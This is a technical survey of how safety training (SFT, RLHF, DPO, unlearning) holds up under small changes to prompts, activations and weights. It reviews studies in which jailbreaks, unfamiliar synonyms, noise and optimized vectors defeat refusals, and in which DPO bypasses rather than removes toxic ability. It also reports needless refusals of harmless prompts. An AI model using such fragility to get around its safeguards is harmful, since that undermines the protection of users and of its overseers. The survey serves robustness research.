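# Local robustness of safety-trained language models to small changes in inputs, activations and weights

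## Safety training and the meaning of local robustness

A safety-trained language model is the neural network behind a chatbot, trained to refuse harmful requests, prefer safe answers or lose dangerous knowledge. Its local robustness is the degree to which that behaviour survives small changes, such as a reworded prompt, noise in the numbers the network computes, or a slight alteration of the network itself. These changes happen even without an attacker. Companies store models with fewer bits to save memory, customers train them further on their own data, and users type things that nobody foresaw. Developers test safety on one finished model with one set of prompts, but people then use slightly different models and prompts, so local robustness affects whether the test results still hold.

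### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a widely studied model family, gives typical sizes. The version with 8 billion weights has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and passes each token through 32 layers of computation.

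Inside the model each token becomes a vector, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds two contributions to it, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

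The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each vocabulary token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first word of an answer, often the word that starts a refusal, depends on the activation at that last position. Noise in the weights affects every conversation because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. The model computes activations afresh on each run, so noise in an activation affects only that run.

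### Four kinds of safety training

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If asked for the capital of France, it may respond with more questions about capitals. Safety training is any later training meant to make the model refuse, avoid or forget harmful content.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches by imitation. People, or another model, write the answers that developers want, refusals included, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token:

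$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the written answer and $\pi_\theta$ the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is the pretraining loss on different data, with the prompt's own tokens left out so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. The datasets can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The loss settles what should follow those prompts. What follows an off-distribution prompt, one unlike the examples used in the training stage, is left to generalization.

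Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Labellers rank several answers to one prompt, and a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$ by minimizing $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn reward, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

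$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's. It is zero when the two models agree, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer together. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The penalty restrains outputs only on the training prompts, and it does not measure how far the weights have moved.

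Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The best solution to the RLHF problem multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the result by a factor $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is equal for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels from the difference of their rewards, and the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the language model:

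$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log(q_w/q_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $q_w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is how many times more likely the model makes the preferred answer than the starting model did, and $q_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. At the start of training both ratios equal 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to the loss. Each step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The loss depends only on the size of $q_w$ relative to $q_l$, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

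Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the aim as a comparison: the model should end up behaving like one that never saw a chosen forget set, while keeping its performance on the remaining data, the retain set. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Its loss has no lower limit and keeps pushing after an example is gone, and in their tests the model soon produced gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

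$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The NPO loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. Developers usually add an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), another method, representation misdirection (RMU), steers activations on hazardous text towards random directions and keeps those on harmless text near their old values. Neither NPO nor RMU checks during training whether a little further training would bring the knowledge back, an effect researchers call relearning.

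Leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of such training, often with specialist models that developers merge at the end. But all four objectives, in their standard form, evaluate the model at its current weights, with unperturbed activations, on the prompts the developers collected. None has a term for how the model behaves when these change slightly, so a model can have a low training loss even if small changes would break its refusals.

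### A formal definition

Let $S(\theta)$ be a safety score for a model with weights $\theta$. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use a convenient one: a judge marks each answer to a harmful test prompt 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe, and $S$ is the mean. The attack success rate (ASR) is then $1-S$, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful or non-refusing answer. The name has stuck even for experiments in which nobody attacks anything. A perturbation is a change $\delta$ of stated size, and the perturbation set of radius $r$ contains every change with $\|\delta\|\le r$. For a threshold $\tau$, the model is robust in the worst case if

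$$S(\theta+\delta)\ge\tau \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le r,$$

and robust in the average case if $\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[S(\theta+\delta)]\ge\tau$ when $\delta$ is random noise of a stated size.

A mean score of 0.95 can mean that every perturbation removes 5% of the refusals, or that one in twenty removes all of them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) developed a requirement for classifiers that separates these cases. In the present notation, it is $\Pr_\delta[S(\theta+\delta)\ge\tau]\ge 1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.01$, at least 99% of perturbations must leave the score at or above $\tau$. Sampling can support a claim of this type. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions in weight space leave refusals intact at a noise scale of 0.01, which is what is meant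 by a safety basin around the model. To look for the worst of the remaining directions, which this result does not describe, they used gradient steps to increase the loss, keeping the change the same length as the random noise so that the two cases were comparable. Such a search can prove that a model is fragile, but if it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed.

The same definitions carry over to activations and, less comfortably, to prompts.

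| What changes | Usual measure of size | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, $x\to x'$ | Number of altered tokens | Random substitutions | The most damaging rewording within the limit |
| Activation, $h\to h+\delta$ | Length of $\delta$, often relative to the activation's own spread | Gaussian noise while the model runs | A shift along the most damaging direction |
| Weights, $\theta\to\theta+\delta$ | Length of $\delta$, or noise per weight | Gaussian noise added once, before the run | The most damaging change of equal length |

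Local robustness is hard to define for prompts because a small edit can change the correct response. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes this with $K(x)$, the smallest number of token changes that can remove a prompt's harmful meaning. A guarantee of refusal should not extend to $K(x)$ changes, because the resulting prompt may be harmless. If $K(x)=2$, for example, the largest possible radius is one token. A radius is even less suited to off-distribution prompts. A request in another language may share no tokens with the safety data, so no useful radius around a training prompt would include it. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats perturbation and distribution shift as separate kinds of input variation. Tests on off-distribution prompts measure the attack success rate on a named dataset, without a radius, and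 are only loosely related to local robustness.

Worst-case guarantees need a limit on how fast a model's output can change. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|g(z)-g(z')|\le L\,\|z-z'\| \quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

Suppose a model refuses whenever a continuous refusal score is above zero. If the score on some prompt exceeds zero by a margin $m$, and the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, then no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can remove the refusal. A proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size is called a certificate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a uniform bound on sensitivity guarantees high robustness, but high robustness implies only that sensitivity is low on average. For a large network, the true Lipschitz constant is hard to compute and any provable bound may be too large to be useful, so some methods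 obtain a bound by construction, by averaging the output over random noise (randomized smoothing). The margin also has to come from a continuous score, because a judge's binary verdict jumps between 0 and 1, and the attack success rate (ASR) can stay at zero while the margins shrink from 3 to 0.1.

### Why sizes do not compare

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of a vector, and different norms can give very different values in high dimensions. A vector of 4,096 ones has a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 64, a largest entry of 1, and 4,096 non-zero entries. It is therefore within a radius of 1 under the largest-entry norm but far outside it under the Euclidean norm. In what follows, "length" means the Euclidean norm.

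Even with a fixed norm, the size of a disturbance is hard to interpret, because the scale of a network's internal numbers is partly arbitrary. Multiplying an activation by ten and dividing the weights that read it by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but a shift of a given length in that activation then has a tenth of the effect. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) handles this in a theoretical setting by giving every undisturbed activation length 1 and every output weight vector length at most 1. Experiments on real models use different scales. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to weights in absolute units and noise to activations as a fraction of the activations' standard deviation. A weight setting of 2 and an activation setting of 0.08 therefore have no common unit, and one cannot tell from the numbers alone which disturbance is smaller.

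Chen and colleagues observe that, under a rank condition on the embedding layer, where tokens become vectors, for any change to that layer's weights, some change to the input has the same effect. They conclude that a model that is fragile to weight changes is also fragile to input changes. This holds for inputs that can vary continuously, but the required input may not correspond to any actual string of tokens, and the two changes need not be the same size.

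### Why an ASR needs a companion

A perturbation large enough to weaken refusals may also damage the model's other abilities, and ASR alone cannot distinguish the two effects. Liu and colleagues added increasing noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored its responses with three automatic judges, and tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity was 8.3 without noise, 15.9 at the second-strongest noise level and 22.3 at the strongest. Between those two noise levels, the ASR rose from 31.5% to 56.0% according to a refusal-phrase check and from 37.3% to 62.7% according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, but fell from 25.7% to 23.3% according to the classifier that accompanies the HarmBench test set. The noisier model probably lost its stock refusals without gaining much ability to give competent harmful answers, though the three rates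 alone do not prove it.

A judge that looks for usable harmful content may also give an excellent safety score to a model that a perturbation has reduced to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem in unlearning, where a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten perfectly. Measuring perplexity or accuracy on ordinary tasks under the same perturbation shows whether safety failed in a working model or the model stopped working.

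### A linear example

The distance between average and worst case is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Let the refusal score be linear in a 4,096-dimensional activation $h$,

$$s(h)=w\cdot h-b,\qquad \|w\|=1,$$

with refusal whenever $s(h)>0$, and let the margin on some harmful prompt be 3. A shift $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\|\delta\|$ in size, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and every shift shorter than 3 leaves the refusal standing. The limit is exact: $\delta=-3w$ has length 3 and brings the score to zero, which removes the refusal.

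Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate has an expected squared length of 4,096, so its length is about 64, more than twenty times that of the earlier shift that was enough to break the refusal. The noise changes the score by $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, a Gaussian with variance $\sum_i w_i^2=1$. The refusal fails only if this change is below $-3$, which happens about 0.13% of the time. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions perpendicular to $w$, where it doesn't affect the score.

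| Noise per coordinate | Typical length | Chance that the refusal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 3 | Below $10^{-800}$ |
| 1 | 64 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 128 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 192 | 16% |

The shift in the first row is as long as the fatal shift but is harmless in practice. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that, for a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, a change in a random direction must be on the order of $\sqrt d$ times longer than the shortest change that flips the decision to have the same effect. For $d=4096$, that factor is 64. This also holds for curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The paper also showed that the factor drops to about $\sqrt{d/m}$ if someone can choose the best direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Control over a random 1% of the dimensions cuts it from 64 to 10, so a mostly random change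 can still be dangerous.

The example also shows that the sizes of weight changes and activation changes are not directly comparable. Suppose the activation $h$ has length 100. Changing $w$ by a vector of length 0.03 in the direction opposite to $h$ lowers the score by 3, as much as the activation shift of length 3. The hundredfold difference comes from the length of $h$, so we cannot infer from it whether weights or activations are more fragile.

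Real models are less robust than the 0.13% suggests. Margins vary between prompts, and a prompt with a margin of 1 fails 16% of the time under the same noise, so a few borderline prompts can account for most of an average ASR. The noise also applies at every token. If each of 200 tokens carried an independent 0.13% risk of failure, and one failure were enough to ruin the answer, about 24% of answers would fail. Real failures aren't independent and don't always ruin the answer, but a small risk per token can still add up over a long reply.

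For weights the linear picture needs a correction. Near the end of training the slope of the training loss is close to zero, and what governs small changes is sharpness, how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away. To second order, the average rise over random directions at a given distance depends on the mean curvature across all directions, while the worst-case rise depends on the largest curvature in any one. A few sharp directions among billions barely affect the first and decide the second. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, found that kind of concentration when they looked for the neurons most related to safety: perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in the safety-training loss. They estimate the distance the weights can move before behaviour turns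 unsafe as

$$\delta\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau_{\mathcal L}-\mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}}},$$

where $\tau_{\mathcal L}$ is the highest tolerable loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest curvature among the safety-related weights. Four times the curvature halves the distance. The formula drops the remaining slope and all higher-order terms, so it is an estimate and not a certificate, but it gives training something to aim at. Yang and colleagues replace the ordinary preference loss with its approximate worst value over small changes to those weights, which adds the missing term for what happens nearby.

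## Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning compared in a synthetic language

The usual safety-training losses have no term for behaviour under small changes, but some may still produce more robust refusals than others. Commercial models are poorly suited to testing this because developers combine several methods and rarely release the intermediate versions. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by inventing a small artificial language. They taught it to one model, gave copies of that model three kinds of safety training, and compared the copies' behaviour and weights.

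### Tasks and content

Whether a request is dangerous depends on both its task and its content. "Design a bomb" is dangerous, but "design a bicycle" and "tell me the history of bombs" are not. The artificial language reproduces this. Each prompt contains two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens, which represent the content. Each task token stands for a function that replaces every token with another, one to one. The model has to apply both functions to every text token. If one function turns k into m and the other turns m into t, the right answer for k is t.

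The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand a starting symbol at random into smaller symbols until only tokens remain. Jain and colleagues split the symbols at the third of six levels into a mostly safe group and a mostly unsafe group. Of the ten task tokens in the safety data, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six are safe when the text comes from the mostly safe group and unsafe when it comes from the mostly unsafe group. A prompt is unsafe if both its tasks are unsafe for its text, and the correct answer is then a refusal, written as a repeated "null" token.

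The model is tiny, with six layers and about three million weights. Jain and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps of pretraining and instruction training, then for 10,000 steps of safety training with each method. They ran every method at two values of the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights: $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$.

Supervised fine-tuning used only the correct answers. The unlearning loss also penalized the unwanted answer:

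$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}=\ell(y_w)-\gamma\,\ell(y_l),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 or 0.01. This is gradient ascent held in check by normal training on the preferred answer, so the results do not cover NPO or RMU. The DPO loss also departed from the standard one. It was $-\log\sigma(\beta\log q_w-\gamma\log q_l)$ with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$ or $0.002$, which gives the preferred answer 10 or 50 times the weight of the rejected one. Standard DPO weights them equally. The unequal weights leave less room for the loss to fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

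### Results on unfamiliar prompts

On prompts like those in training, all six models were nearly perfect. They carried out at least 98.6% of safe instructions and refused at least 99.6% of unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues then built three off-distribution tests of 1,000 prompts each, modelled on known types of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request):

- Mixed tasks: one task is safe for the text and the other unsafe.
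- Mixed content: the text comes from a rule higher up the tree, so it contains both safe and unsafe material.
- Unfamiliar task: one task token never appeared in safety training, but has the same function as a token that did. It resembles a request in a language that the safety data left out.

The table shows each model's attack success rate (ASR), measured here as its percentage accuracy in carrying out instructions it should have refused.

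| Method | Learning rate | Mixed tasks | Mixed content | Unfamiliar task | Familiar unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | $10^{-4}$ | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 5.0 |
| Unlearning | $10^{-5}$ | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 31.2 |
| DPO | $10^{-4}$ | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 | 11.8 |
| DPO | $10^{-5}$ | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 40.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | $10^{-4}$ | 88.1 | 100 | 100 | 51.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | $10^{-5}$ | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |

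Unlearning generalized best on mixed tasks, with DPO a few points behind and supervised fine-tuning far behind both. The gap between unlearning and DPO is small enough that another training run might reverse their order. Every method failed on the other two tests. A model that refused nearly all familiar unsafe prompts carried out more than nine in ten of them when one token was replaced with an unfamiliar synonym.

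The larger learning rate nearly halved the ASR of unlearning and DPO on mixed tasks, but raised it by two to six points on mixed content and unfamiliar tasks. Stronger training on the collected prompts therefore did not lead to wider generalization. The learning rate also matters in real models. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that a supervised model's balance between safety and needless refusals depended more on the learning rate than on extra computation or a different set of examples.

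The right-hand column is odd because supervised fine-tuning at the smaller learning rate refused 100% of familiar unsafe prompts and also scored 72.8% for carrying them out, which cannot both be true of the same answers. The instruction score is probably computed by giving the model the correct earlier tokens of the forbidden answer and testing whether it predicts the next one. The score would then measure how readily a model continues an unsafe answer that has already begun, and would be high for any model whose refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens. If the other columns use the same scoring, they may overstate how often a model would begin an unsafe answer unaided.

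### What the training changed

Jain and colleagues traced these results to the MLP weights, MLP being another name for a layer's feed-forward network. Let $W$ be one of these weight matrices before safety training and $W+\Delta W$ the same matrix afterwards. For an incoming activation $a$, the trained model computes $Wa+\Delta W a$, the old result plus a correction. Any matrix can be broken down into simple pieces by singular value decomposition, which gives

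$$\Delta W a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i .$$

Each piece adds $u_i$ in proportion to the activation's component along $v_i$. The $v_i$ therefore determine which inputs receive a correction, and the $u_i$ determine its direction.

The measured values of $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)$ were large for unsafe prompts and close to zero for safe ones, and only the first few pieces mattered. Safety training had added a small transformation that had almost no effect on safe prompts. The difference between unsafe and safe prompts was larger for DPO and unlearning than for supervised fine-tuning, and it was also larger at the higher learning rate.

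The paper's "null space" claim concerns the $u_i$, which lay mostly in the left null space of $W$, the set of output directions at right angles to everything $W$ can produce. The paper claims that the correction sends the results for unsafe inputs in a previously unused direction, where later layers can distinguish them. It does not claim that the original weights ignored unsafe inputs.

Part of this follows from the shape of the matrix. In this model $W$ turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. A high value is unsurprising, because even a randomly chosen output direction would have three quarters of its squared length in the left null space. A comparison with a model that received more instruction training without refusals is better evidence, because that model's weight changes lay much less in the left null space.

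If the correction works as described, safe and unsafe prompts should drift apart inside the model. Jain and colleagues averaged the activations of each group to get two centres, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$, and gave each prompt the score

$$\tau=\|a-\mu_U\|-\|a-\mu_S\|,$$

which is positive for a prompt nearer the safe centre and negative for one nearer the unsafe centre. After safety training the two groups formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers, and the distance was larger for DPO and unlearning. The unsafe cluster also narrowed towards a single line. After DPO, its main direction accounted for about 62% of the cluster's total variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

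They also measured how sensitive the score of the model's top-ranked next token was to tiny changes in the input, using the length of the gradient, $\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$. Safety training lowered this local sensitivity for unsafe prompts, most of all with DPO and unlearning, and raised it for safe ones. That makes sense, since all unsafe prompts now share one answer while safe prompts still need different ones. But the gradient length at a single point is not a Lipschitz constant, and it tracks one token's score rather than the margin between refusing and complying, so it doesn't certify robustness. The lower sensitivity is also consistent with the failures in the table, because replacing a task token produces a different input, where the gradient at the original prompt may not predict how the model behaves.

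Most of this evidence is correlational, so Jain and colleagues also intervened on the weights, setting them to $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.5. Separation between the clusters grew steadily with $\alpha$. For supervised fine-tuning, raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the model more resistant to the jailbreaks with little loss on safe prompts, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. DPO and unlearning did not improve in the same way.

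### Why look-alike inputs escape

Suppose a correction has a single piece with $\sigma=10$, activations have length 1, and the model refuses when the correction is longer than 3. A familiar unsafe prompt with $v\cdot a=0.6$ gets a correction of length 6, so the model refuses. A safe prompt with $v\cdot a=0.01$ gets a correction of length 0.1, so the model answers normally. If unusual wording gives an unsafe prompt an activation with $v\cdot a=0.03$, the correction has length 0.3, and the model answers as it would have before safety training. It can still answer because $W$ has hardly changed.

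The numbers in this example are invented, but a random vector of length 1 in 192 dimensions typically has an overlap of only $1/\sqrt{192}\approx 0.07$ with any fixed direction, which here would give a correction of 0.7. Real activations are not random, but an input that has little in common with the safety data would still tend to have little overlap with $v$, even if nobody had designed it to avoid the correction.

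The measurements fit this explanation. For mixed content and unfamiliar tasks, the correction was about as small as for safe prompts, the activations moved towards the safe cluster, and the local sensitivity rose towards safe levels. Mixed tasks, which the models refused more often, stayed further from safe prompts. Jain and colleagues saw the same gradual shift when they appended one to ten artificial vectors to a prompt and optimized them to undo the refusal. The activations came closer to those of safe prompts as the number of vectors increased.

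The analysis covers only successful attacks and concentrates on late layers, which weakens the causal reading. Models that are about to carry out an instruction probably look alike in those layers, so some of the resemblance may be an effect of compliance. The size of the correction is better evidence, but the activation entering a late layer already reflects changes that training made earlier in the network.

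### Checks on Llama

To test whether these results hold in real models, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short prompts with the same structure (such as "design" plus "cycle") and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. They compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models but not in the base models. In Llama-2, the activations for unsafe prompts had rotated further from their directions in the base model than those for safe prompts. The weight changes lay largely in the left null space of the original weights.

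The Llama experiments compare Meta's base models with its finished chat models. Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the measured change combines the effects of both, and the null-space result lacks the comparison that made it informative in the small model. The experiments also cannot rank the three methods, because they never apply them separately. They support the clustering but do not show how much of it comes from safety training.

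### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked a related question of a model trained on real text: does DPO remove a harmful ability, or route around it? They used GPT2-medium, an old model with 24 layers, and studied toxic language, not refusals. An MLP layer's output can be written as

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i ,$$

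where $\sigma$ is now the layer's activation function and each $v_i$ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely. The layer adds $v_i$ in proportion to how well the incoming activation matches $k_i$. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's activations (it was right 94% of the time) and looked for the $v_i$ that pointed the same way. Several of them promoted swear words and insults.

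They then applied DPO using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic vectors were still there, and every block of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO, so the weights had barely changed direction. Training had instead shifted the activation reaching the toxic vectors by a roughly constant offset, out of the region where it matched their $k_i$.

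The offset came from tiny changes to many vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative value, which flips the sign of their contribution. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues enlarged the regions that trigger a few toxic vectors. Toxicity returned to 0.458 and perplexity stayed at 23.3, so the model had kept its ability to produce toxic text after DPO but had stopped using it.

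They suspected that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the change small and spread out, because ordinary fine-tuning in earlier work had produced larger changes concentrated in late layers, but they did not test this. Jain and colleagues found the same kind of correction after all three methods, of which only DPO compares the model with a reference model. However, they looked mainly at late layers, so their results don't show how widely each method spreads its changes.

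*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with Lee as a co-author, examined GPT-2 and three newer models and found the explanation incomplete. The researchers gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model the activity they had after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, where toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.488, compared with 0.241 after full DPO. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction.

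The follow-up also holds that DPO bypasses the harmful ability, but attributes this to a balance among hundreds of thousands of neurons instead of a few quiet ones. It infers that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring the harm back. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments did not measure robustness to noise.

### Is the change small, separate and specific to unsafe inputs?

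Newer work supports the idea that preference training makes a low-dimensional change. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied one layer's activations from a preference-trained model into its base model. Four components, with about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect, measured as the difference in probability between preferred and rejected answers. That difference need not match what a model writes on its own.

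*MetaSteer* (2026) derives a similar result. For two possible next tokens with output vectors $e_+$ and $e_-$, the softmax normalization cancels and the difference in log-probability is $h\cdot(e_+-e_-)$, where $h$ is the final activation. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $e_+-e_-$ for every prompt, so to a first approximation DPO shifts the activation along one fixed direction. This resembles the offset in GPT-2 more than the correction in the artificial language, which depends on the input. A fixed shift would also apply to unfamiliar prompts, but it might not be large enough to change their answers. The approximation also holds only for small changes.

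It is more doubtful that the change is specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models further on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change along those directions. Keeping these directions made both kinds of training more effective than keeping random ones. Removing these directions from a mixed update reduced harm and usefulness together. The pattern also held for a model whose only safety training was DPO.

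Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate largely the same subspaces. This is compatible with the separate clusters, because safe and unsafe prompts can occupy different positions in a shared space. For example, points at $+1$ and $-1$ on a line are easy to separate, though each group spans the same line. The results are evidence against a self-contained safety module that a developer could find, freeze and protect during later training.

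Unsafe prompts also get through only partly because they resemble safe inputs. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the direction that represents harmfulness in a model from the one linked to refusing. Some successful jailbreaks were represented as harmless, as the clustering account predicts, but others were represented as harmful and still did not trigger a refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both directions together, which cut the average ASR by a factor of more than four on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

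### From the grammar to large models

An artificial language allows control that natural text does not. All three methods started from identical weights, and every prompt had a definite label. The unfamiliar task tokens had exactly the same meaning as familiar ones, and the models' failures on them could not be due to ignorance of the task. The experiment shows that these methods can suppress a behaviour almost completely on the training prompts and leave it nearly untouched on equivalent ones. It does not show how often this happens in a model with thousands of times more weights and far more varied safety data, which may well have learned that a request means the same thing in two languages.

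Refusal is also simpler in the grammar, because the null answer first appears in safety training and the model has to learn it from scratch. Real base models are pretrained on text that contains many refusals. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful prompts, and that switching off fewer than 1% of their MLP neurons reduced this to zero. Safety training in such models may strengthen an existing mechanism as much as it adds a new transformation. Separate searches of the same model found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average, so this mechanism is not one fixed set of neurons.

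The ranking of methods has not carried over cleanly. Yu and colleagues trained three models with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, then measured the ASR on two sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, that neither method had seen:

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% / 52.9% | 17.0% / 12.5% | 17.0% / 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% / 7.5% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
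| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% / 30.0% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 16.4% / 5.6% |

Each cell gives the HarmBench result, then the AdvBench result. The methods tie on two models, and supervised fine-tuning does clearly better on the third. But they used different training data, so unlike the artificial-language experiment, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Needless refusals also complicate the comparison. Llama-3-8B refused 18.8% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 2.8% after DPO.

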